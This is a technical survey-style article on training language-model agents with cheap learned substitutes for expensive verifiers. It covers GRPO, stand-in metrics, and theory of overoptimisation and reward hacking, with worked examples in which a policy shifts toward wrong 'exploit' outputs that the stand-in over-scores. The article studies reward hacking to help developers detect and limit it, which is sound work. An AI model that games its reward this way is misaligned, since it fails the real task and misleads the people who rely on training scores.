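# Training a language-model agent against a cheap learned substitute for an expensive verifier

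## The expensive verifier, the learned stand-in and the training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model produces outputs for a task, a tool scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Every output needs a score, but for much of the work that developers now want from language models, the only trustworthy score comes from something slow or costly: a software project's test suite, a simulator, a laboratory assay, or a large language model judging the output. Developers therefore often train a second, cheaper model to predict that score, and use its predictions to reward the first model.

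The language model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for each task. The expensive verifier is the *true verifier*, and its score is the *true reward*. The learned model that replaces it during training is the *stand-in*, and its score is the *proxy reward*. The optimiser uses only the proxy reward. If the stand-in gives high scores to outputs that the true verifier would not, training can make those outputs more common, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

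### One training step

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain how reinforcement learning terms apply to text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the whole response is a trajectory. When the policy works as an agent, it runs commands and reads the results before deciding what to do next, and the trajectory includes these tool calls and their results. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*.

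A widely used recipe for the update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used again for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The policy answers the same task several times. GRPO then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group and computes an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

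Suppose the policy writes four patches for a bug report. The test suite passes the first and fails the other three, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The passing patch gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each failing patch gets −0.58. The optimiser raises the probability of every token in the first patch in proportion to 1.73 and lowers the probability of every token in the others in proportion to 0.58. All tokens in a patch get the same advantage, including those that didn't affect whether it passed.

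Clipping helps keep each update small by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value under the policy that sampled it. A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model, also discourages drift over the whole run. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's.

For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the strength of the update equals the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of $G$ outputs are correct. One pass in four gives 0.43 and two in four give 0.5. A unanimous group gives zero, so the policy learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. (Of the two variants in their title, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation and DAPO throws unanimous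 groups away.)

Suppose a stand-in scores the same four patches and wrongly accepts the second one, a *false positive*. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1, so GRPO reinforces the wrong patch as strongly as the right one. On a task where all four patches fail, the test suite would produce no update, but one false positive gives a wrong patch an advantage of 1.73 and moves the policy toward it. In a *false negative*, the stand-in rejects a patch that the true verifier accepts. If that patch is the only correct one in the group, all four rewards are 0 and the group produces no update.

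### What the verifier costs

The loop needs many verdicts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for every question. Hard tasks need the largest groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that recovering 95% of the update an unlimited group would give takes 11 outputs for a task the policy solves half the time and 69 for a task it solves 5% of the time. Many verdicts also contribute nothing to the update, because every output in the group receives the same one. Bay and Yearick estimate that, with eight outputs per task, this happens in 44% of groups on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems.

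When the true verifier is a large model, waiting for its verdicts can take longer than the rest of the training step. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, trained a model to follow detailed instructions and used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to judge requirements that code cannot check, such as style. Each step produced 16 replies to each of 32 prompts. Judging those 512 replies on eight data-centre GPUs took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the step. At that pace, judging alone would take almost 22 days over 10,400 steps, the length of the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Using a commercial model through an API does not help much. In *Silence the Judge* (2026), calls to GPT-4o took one to two minutes each under a limit of two queries a second, and they took up 58–63% of training time.

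Formal checking is slow too. *JURY-RL* (2026) used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check one answer for each of 128 questions per step. This added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100, while a judge with 72 billion parameters added 80. Reusing stored results reduced the time spent on Lean as the run went on, but this helps only when the same answers recur.

For agents, running the environment takes time and money, as does verifying the result. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. A real app often takes seconds to respond to each action, and they estimate that training requires one to ten million actions. They also estimate that running 100 cloud instances at once costs about 24,000 US dollars a day. Machine-learning engineering is an extreme case because the agent's steps include training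 and evaluating models. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) calls ordinary reinforcement learning in this setting "prohibitively slow". Even one extra second per rollout adds up to 278 worker-hours over a million rollouts, according to *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Running an agent can take much longer than scoring it. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts of software agents and found that an average rollout took 2,308 seconds and the reward 41 to 180 seconds, at most 7.2% of the combined time. The slowest of the three reward sources was a learned model that explores the repository before giving a verdict. Speed is therefore a poor reason to replace a test suite in that setting. A better reason is the work needed to get the tests running at all. Each repository needs its own container, an isolated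 workspace with the right dependencies installed, and many repositories never build successfully and so drop out of the training data (Sun, Song and colleagues, *SWE-World*, 2026). *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes fixing repository issues as a task with an "expensive oracle", and writing short programs from a description as one with a cheap oracle.

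A plain learned stand-in adds little time to training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), the average step took 121.6 seconds with random rewards, which take no time to compute, and 131.6 seconds with a learned reward model.

### Three substitutions

What the learned model replaces differs from project to project, and so does what can go wrong.

The narrowest substitution replaces only the final verdict. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a model that reads a software agent's whole trajectory and predicts whether the patch would pass the tests. The agent still works in a real container and every error message it reads is genuine, so the stand-in's errors can affect training only through the reward at the end.

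A learned substitute can replace some of the agent's tools as well as the verifier, by predicting their replies during the task. In SWE-World, a real file system handles browsing and editing, while one model predicts what the agent's programs would print and another predicts the test report. An error in the predicted program output can reach the agent mid-task and change what it does next. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026), which uses a simulated call centre, distinguishes surrogates that output a summary figure from surrogates that generate the simulation's course step by step. An agent can train inside only the second kind, which must produce at least every variable that the agent observes.

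When the true verifier is already a language model, developers replace a large judge with a smaller one. Peng and colleagues, for example, distilled QwQ-32B's verdicts into a checker with 7 billion parameters. Both judges read the same text and answer the same question. Neither executes anything, so even the "true" reward is a model's judgment, though a better-informed one.

### Training a stand-in from logged verdicts

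Developers almost always collect outputs, run the true verifier once on each, store the results and train a model to predict them. Shum and colleagues had two families of models, Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4, attempt software tasks from several public collections, and labelled each trajectory by running the tests. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to read a trajectory and then output a single token, YES or NO. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model assigns 0.72 to YES and 0.08 to NO, the reward is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. Because this reward is graded rather than pass-or-fail, it can rank two failing patches that would both get zero from the test suite.

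How well the stand-in works depends a good deal on the number of logged verdicts it is trained on. Shum and colleagues tested their models by having each pick the best of up to 32 attempts at a task. Models trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally picked better as the number of attempts grew, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 could pick worse. The researchers attribute this to larger pools more often containing an unfamiliar trajectory to which the model wrongly gives a top score. Picking the highest-scoring attempt is already a mild form of optimisation against the stand-in, and reinforcement learning optimises against it much more strongly. Trajectory length is also a practical obstacle. A model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while one limited to 128,000 could score 99.5%.

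A log also becomes outdated as the policy changes. It records verdicts on outputs from whichever models produced them, but during training the stand-in must score *on-policy outputs*, those of the policy at the current step. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may not be enough to supervise a changed policy. It therefore generated new training data from the policy's latest outputs and continued training the reward model on that data, with 10% of older data mixed in.

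### Measuring a stand-in

Before training, developers compare the stand-in with the true verifier on outputs that both have scored. The following invented counts cover 100 outputs.

| | True verifier accepts | True verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in accepts | 30 | 20 (false positives) | 50 |
| Stand-in rejects | 10 (false negatives) | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that deserve acceptance, 30 / 50 = 0.60. *Recall* is the share of deserving outputs that the stand-in accepts, 30 / 40 = 0.75. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares cheap judges with a frontier model on precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of the two (0.67 here).

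Precision depends on the policy as well as on the stand-in. Suppose the stand-in accepts three quarters of correct outputs and one third of wrong ones. Its precision is 0.60 when the policy is right 40% of the time, but only 0.20 when the policy is right 10% of the time. A stand-in that does reasonably well on a balanced test set can therefore give most of its rewards to wrong outputs on hard tasks.

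Two further measures use the scores themselves. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If the stand-in in the table gives 0.9 to everything it accepts and 0.1 to everything it rejects, its AUC is 0.71. *Expected calibration error* measures how closely scores match the actual share of correct outputs, so that a score of 0.9 should mean a 90% chance of being correct. To calculate it, one groups outputs by score, finds the absolute difference between each group's average score and its share of correct outputs, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. In the example, 60% of the outputs that scored 0.9 are correct, a difference of 0.30, and 20% of those that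 scored 0.1 are correct, a difference of 0.10. The two groups are the same size, so the calibration error is 0.20.

Shum and colleagues argue that training needs a stand-in with both good ranking and good calibration. They had two stand-ins that improved best-of-several selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, yet training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The one that trained smoothly had an AUC higher by 0.095 and a calibration error about a third as large. Because it was better on both measures, the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. There is some reason to think ranking mattered more, at least under GRPO, because adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Calibration errors do harm under GRPO when they differ between outputs for the same task, or when developers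 add the score to another reward.

The *proxy gap* is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward on the same outputs. In the table it is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. In Cao and colleagues' results, the gap is much larger. On 149 synthetic app tasks, a vision-language model judged that their best agent had succeeded in 71.8%, while checks written into the apps' code confirmed 49.0%. A gap near zero is limited evidence that the proxy is accurate, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. Twenty of each would leave no gap but still misdirect much of the training.

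### When the true verifier is wrong

All these measures are based on the true verifier's verdict, which is often wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, and found that some patches that pass all the developers' tests are still incorrect, in part because vague issue descriptions misled the tools that wrote the patches. Correct patches can also fail the tests, because, as Shum and colleagues note, tests taken from GitHub are often too specific or unrelated to the issue.

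These errors are separate from the stand-in's, and the table cannot show them. Suppose that 10 of the 40 patches the tests accept are wrong. A stand-in that reproduced the test suite perfectly would reward all ten and have a precision and recall of 1, while one that correctly rejected only those ten would have ten false negatives and a recall of 0.75. The ten false negatives in the table could be these patches. More logged verdicts make a stand-in match the test suite more closely, including its mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires better tests, people who read the patches, or a *reference panel* of stronger judges that developers keep out of training and use only to evaluate the finished policy.

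## Theory: what the agent optimises after the score is replaced

Replacing the true verifier with a stand-in changes one number in the training loop, the reward, and that number determines what training maximises. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives output $y$ on task $x$, where $y$ can be a single answer or an agent's whole trajectory. Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward and $r(x,y)$ for the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the two objectives as averages over tasks and over the policy's own outputs:

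$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)], \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)].$$

The developer wants a high $J$. GRPO computes its advantages from $\hat r$ alone, so $J$ does not appear in the update. True reward rises only to the extent that outputs with high proxy rewards also satisfy the true verifier.

Adding the same error to every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, as noted above, and Wahi points out that it doesn't change which of several outputs scores highest either. Errors do harm when they favour some outputs over others.

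### The policy that training aims at

With no restraint, the best policy for $\hat J$ puts all its probability on whichever output has the highest proxy reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). A single wrong output with a top score would then be enough to ruin the policy on that task. The KL penalty changes the objective to

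$$\hat J(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. This objective has an exact solution. Writing $b = 1/\beta$ for the optimisation strength,

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,b\,\hat r(x,y)}}{Z_b(x)},$$

where $Z_b(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective for a single task as $\beta \log Z_b - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi_b$. The best policy therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{b \hat r}$ and rescales. At $b = 20$, an extra 0.1 of proxy reward makes an output 7.4 times as likely relative to the others.

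Differentiating the formula shows how the policy changes as $b$ grows. An output gains probability while its proxy reward is above the policy's current average and loses probability once it is below. For a single task this gives

$$\frac{d\hat J}{db} = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_b}(\hat r) \ge 0, \qquad \frac{dJ}{db} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_b}(\hat r, r).$$

As optimisation gets stronger, proxy reward never falls. True reward rises as long as it is positively correlated with proxy reward on the outputs the policy produces at that strength. When the correlation turns negative, true reward falls and overoptimisation begins.

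The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the optimiser reaches the optimum, but neither is true in real training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar algorithms only approximate this objective, and developers usually stop a run long before it converges. The formula therefore shows which way the proxy reward pushes the policy but doesn't predict how far a particular run will go.

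### An example with three kinds of output

Suppose the starting policy produces three kinds of output on a task. Correct outputs make up 30% and have a proxy reward of 0.8. Ordinary errors make up 69% and have a proxy reward of 0.2. The remaining 1% are exploits, which are wrong but have a proxy reward of 1.0. The true reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for everything else. If a proxy reward above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the proxy is right on 99% of the starting policy's outputs.

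At $b = 5$, the correct outputs have weight $0.30 \times e^{4} = 16.4$, the ordinary errors $0.69 \times e^{1} = 1.9$ and the exploits $0.01 \times e^{5} = 1.5$. Dividing each weight by the total of 19.7 gives the second row of the table.

| $b$ | Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward | Stand-in's accuracy on these outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.690 | 0.010 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 99% |
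| 5 | 0.830 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.645 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 35% |

At first, nearly all the probability that ordinary errors lose goes to correct outputs, and true reward almost triples. It peaks at 0.86 around $b = 6.7$, where the average proxy reward reaches 0.8. Beyond that point, correct outputs score below the average proxy reward and lose probability to exploits. Exploits become more common than correct outputs at $b = 17$, and true reward goes to zero with unlimited optimisation.

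The proxy gap is a poor warning sign here. It is 0.09 at the start, −0.07 at $b = 5$, 0.04 at $b = 10$ and 0.57 at $b = 20$. At $b = 10$, true reward is already falling, yet the gap is less than half its starting value.

Using the stand-in to pick the best of $n$ attempts produces the same rise and fall in true reward. The stand-in selects an exploit if any attempt is one, and otherwise a correct output if there is one, so the true reward is $0.99^n - 0.69^n$. This is 0.87 for 8 attempts, 0.72 for 32 and 0.53 for 64. Shum and colleagues saw a similar decline with stand-ins trained on too few trajectories.

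### What accuracy before training leaves out

The stand-in has 99% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 on the starting policy's outputs. Both measures weight each of its errors by how often the starting policy triggers it, and training changes those frequencies. A test set of 100 logged verdicts has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the stand-in separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly.

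Making exploits rarer only delays the damage. If they started at 0.1% of outputs instead of 1%, they would overtake correct outputs at $b = 28.5$ instead of 17. If their proxy reward were 0.7 instead of 1.0, they would never overtake correct outputs, and true reward would approach 1. The score of the highest-scoring wrong outputs therefore matters more than the share of outputs that the proxy scores incorrectly.

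Some evidence suggests that real verifiers lose accuracy in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that one verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weaker generator, but only 17% from a stronger one. The review adds that no one has directly measured how much tests on fixed outputs understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

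*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds the loss of correlation into its definition of reward hacking. A reward $\hat r$ is a proxy for the true reward $r$ if the two correlate on the behaviour of a base policy, and the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A trained policy raises average speed by having cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the other cars wait.

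They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. If $\rho$ is the correlation on the base policy's outputs and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of true and proxy reward there, then

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio instead, so an output that has become many times more likely adds much less to it. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.96, and the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.74 at $b = 5$, 0.76 at $b = 10$ and 0.35 at $b = 20$. The actual values are 0.83, 0.80 and 0.35.

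This bound holds for any training algorithm, and a developer could estimate everything in it without running the true verifier on the trained policy's outputs. Its weak point is $\rho$, because on a log with no exploits the estimated correlation is 1, so the penalty term disappears and the bound implies a large gain at every strength. For long texts, $\chi^2$ is also hard to estimate, because a few outputs with very large ratios dominate it.

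Laidlaw and colleagues prove the bound for agents using the distribution of situations the agent reaches and actions it takes, whereas the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities one step at a time. Small changes at each step can add up and lead the agent into situations the base policy never reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the usual penalty at its best setting gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. A $\chi^2$ penalty on the distribution of situations and actions gave −47.6.

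A KL penalty can also fail when a stand-in's errors are sometimes huge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if extreme errors are common enough to make the error distribution heavy-tailed, a policy under a KL penalty can earn an arbitrarily high score from the stand-in with no more true reward than the starting model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. A stand-in that outputs a probability cannot produce this case, since its score never exceeds 1, but a KL penalty can still fail with bounded scores, as the three-output example shows. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the sensible limit on KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the stand-in's training data.

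### Hackable pairs of rewards

It would be useful to know whether any imperfect stand-in is safe at every optimisation strength. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\hat J(\pi) < \hat J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

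In the three-output example, the policies at $b = 10$ and $b = 20$ are such a pair. If no such pair exists, raising proxy reward can never lower true reward.

Their main theorem shows that this safety is almost unattainable. If the set contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities (an *open* set), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. In single-step tasks, this is because expected reward is a weighted sum of output probabilities, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in the probabilities raises one reward and lowers the other. In the example, moving a little probability from correct outputs to exploits does this from any starting point. Restricting the set to policies that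 are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because that set is also open.

A proxy reward that is unhackable for deterministic policies can become hackable when policies are random. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but whose proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, because the one omitted room cannot outweigh a difference in the other two. If the robot can act at random, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, for a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. A language model samples its outputs, so the random case applies to it.

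Strictly, the theorem does not cover a neural network. A network has billions of parameters, but the number of texts it might have to continue is vastly larger, so the policies it can represent contain no open set in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a restricted policy set on which a nontrivial pair of rewards is unhackable, and another on which the same pair is hackable. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that isn't equivalent to the true reward. (A 2026 paper on learned environments, discussed below, adds a small condition that the original proof needed.) But the existence of such a proxy gives no reason to think that fitting a model to logged verdicts will find it.

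The definition is also very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if their true rewards barely differ or no training run would ever reach either of them. It is also symmetric, so a policy with high true reward but low proxy reward counts against the proxy as much as an exploit does, although training would be unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee but leaves open how soon and how badly a particular proxy fails in practice.

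### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Many substitutes give only a pass or a fail, either directly or because developers convert their scores. The predicted outcome then depends surprisingly strongly on how one models training.

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the ratio of correct to incorrect outputs among them stays the same. As $b$ grows, rejected outputs disappear and true reward approaches the stand-in's precision on the starting outputs. If the developer in the three-output example used the 0.5 cut-off as the reward, true reward would end at 0.30 / 0.31 = 0.97 instead of collapsing. The hypothetical stand-in that accepted three quarters of correct outputs and a third of wrong ones would bring true reward to 0.60 on the easier tasks but only 0.20 on the hard ones.

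*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It models GRPO with a verifier that accepts a fixed share of correct outputs and a fixed share of wrong ones, and proves that where training ends depends only on the sign of Youden's index, the first share minus the second. If the index is positive, the probability of wrong outputs goes to zero and the verifier's errors only slow learning. If it is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate. The stand-in above has an index of 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42, so under this model the policy would eventually be right every time, even on the hard tasks.

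The two predictions differ because Rad and colleagues assume that every kind of wrong output has the same chance of acceptance, so all wrong approaches do equally well, and worse than correct ones. A learned stand-in usually gives the same output the same score, and its errors concentrate on particular features, which the policy can learn to produce. In the three-output example, Youden's index falls from 0.99 on the starting outputs to 0.56 at $b = 5$ and 0.02 at $b = 10$, because exploits make up a growing share of the wrong outputs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that when verifier errors are systematic, neither Youden's index nor the overall error rate reliably predicts how training turns out.

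Systematic errors do not always spread, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on real but weak test suites and found that the share of false positives did not grow. Still, in one run, nearly half of the reward the tests gave in error went to code with real bugs, which clustered on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

A pass-or-fail reward can also do worse than the KL-regularised optimum suggests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, follow the path of training instead of its endpoint. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the probability of acceptance, which is also the proxy reward, and let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted outputs. Correctness is then $p(1-q)$, and its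 rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where dots denote rates of change during training. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the run contains an earlier and a later policy with higher reward but lower correctness at the later one if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks displace correct outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. Suppose acceptance rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while the share of hacks rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.39, even though the reward curve rises. If the share of hacks had risen only to 0.22, correctness would have increased slightly.

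The verifier rewards hacks and correct outputs equally, but the share of hacks can still grow because gradient training strengthens common outputs faster than rare ones with the same reward. In the simplest case, with one task and one output of each kind, Moya and colleagues show that the share of hacks grows exactly when hacks are already more common than correct outputs. Shared parameters can be another cause, because learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones can also strengthen whatever correct outputs have in common with hacks, and this may strengthen hacks more than correct outputs.

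In their simulations with small artificial policies, the outcome depended on how many accepted outputs were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness and reward both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Reward and correctness also diverged in a language model they trained with GRPO, and they reversed this by checking some accepted outputs. A learned substitute is therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where false positives can outnumber correct outputs from the start.

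The proposition assumes a fixed verifier without false negatives and a policy that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Real training uses sampled groups, clipping, adaptive optimisers and often a KL penalty, and learned substitutes sometimes reject correct outputs. The formula for correctness is an accounting identity, so it still holds for any training method if there are no false negatives. False negatives add one more term. Only the claim that reward must be rising whenever correctness falls depends on following the exact gradient.

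### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

If training strengthens common outputs faster than rare ones, the damage a reward error does depends on how often the policy already produces the misscored output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors on this basis by their effect on true reward.

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, because maximising proxy reward then leads to the bad output. Giving a bad output a middling score can also do harm if the policy produces that output much more often than the best one. Training then concentrates on the bad output first and may stay there for a very long time. The best output still scores highest, but the policy produces it so seldom that its probability barely grows.

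An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average at the start of training. An output with such a score loses probability anyway, so the exact score hardly matters. In the three-output example, the ordinary errors score 0.2 instead of 0, which is still below the starting average of 0.39. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces are harmless too, since an output's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability.

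A scoring error is helpful when it gives too low a score to a mediocre output that the policy produces often. The policy then moves directly to the best output instead of getting stuck on the mediocre one, as it would with the correct middling score. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The claim about rare outputs covers only a limited training time, so it is consistent with the three-output example, in which exploits start at 1% and end up dominating. Suppose a stand-in errs only on an exploit with a 1% starting share, by a full point. For a model with feature vectors of length 1, the theorem guarantees that the policy stays within 0.1 of the one trained on true reward (in total variation distance) only until time 0.3, when training has barely begun. If the exploit is ten times rarer, the guarantee lasts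 only 0.23 longer. This is a worst case, and the two policies can stay close for much longer. In the three-output example, plain gradient training initially pushes up the correct outputs about 20 times as hard as the exploits, because it multiplies each output's advantage by its probability. A run could therefore stop with a good policy long before exploits became common, even though the policy that maximises proxy reward produces only exploits.

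It is unclear how far this protection extends to real training. The theory covers one task, exact gradients and a simple model in which an output's score is a linear function of fixed features. The result on helpful errors also requires that strengthening one output does not directly strengthen another. In a neural network, a trick that works on one task may well work on thousands, and each success makes the agent more likely to use it on all the others. Rare exploits also turn up quickly when groups are large. If 1% of the agent's outputs on a task use an exploit, 47% of groups of 64 outputs will contain it at least once.

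Two experiments by Shang and colleagues suggest that the classification is useful even where its assumptions don't hold. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the reply with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for meeting both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Giving graded scores to partly successful outputs, as Shum and colleagues' stand-in does for failing patches, may therefore hinder learning as well as help it.

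In the other experiment, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and tested whether a reward model's ranking accuracy predicted the improvement in true reward, using another reward model as the true reward. Ignoring errors that the theory classes as harmless usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest ranking accuracy may therefore gain little.

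### When the environment is learned as well

Everything so far assumes that the agent acts in a real environment and only the score is a prediction. In SWE-World, the program output that the agent reads is a prediction too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition of hackability to this case. A learned environment is *exploitable* if, under the same reward function, one policy earns more than another in the learned environment but less in the real one.

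On any set of policies that contains an open set, a learned environment is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real one does or one of the two environments gives them all the same value. This remains true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. The proof needs different mathematics from Skalse and colleagues' because expected reward isn't a linear function of the environment's transition probabilities, but it yields their theorem as a special case. Learned environments can be worse than learned rewards when the set of policies is finite. Apart from degenerate cases, a safe imperfect reward exists for every finite set, but the paper constructs a finite set for which no imperfect environment is safe.

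Since exploitability is unavoidable in general, the paper asks when it is small. It ignores disagreements unless each environment prefers its favourite policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the learned environment's predictions for any single step, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of what happens next. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no disagreement larger than $\varepsilon$ exists as long as the agent's effective horizon is at most

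$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. A simpler and slightly stricter rule than the full bound is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the error per step. With a 1% error per step and a tolerance of 0.1, the full bound allows a horizon of 3.7 steps and the simpler rule allows 3.2. A horizon of 50 steps would require an error of about 0.004% per step.

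The results assume a finite number of fully observed states. A language-model agent observes only what its commands return, although one can treat the whole interaction history as the state. A more serious problem is that $\delta$ is the error on the *worst* step. A model that predicts program output can be completely wrong about an unusual command, which puts $\delta$ close to 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to little more than one step.

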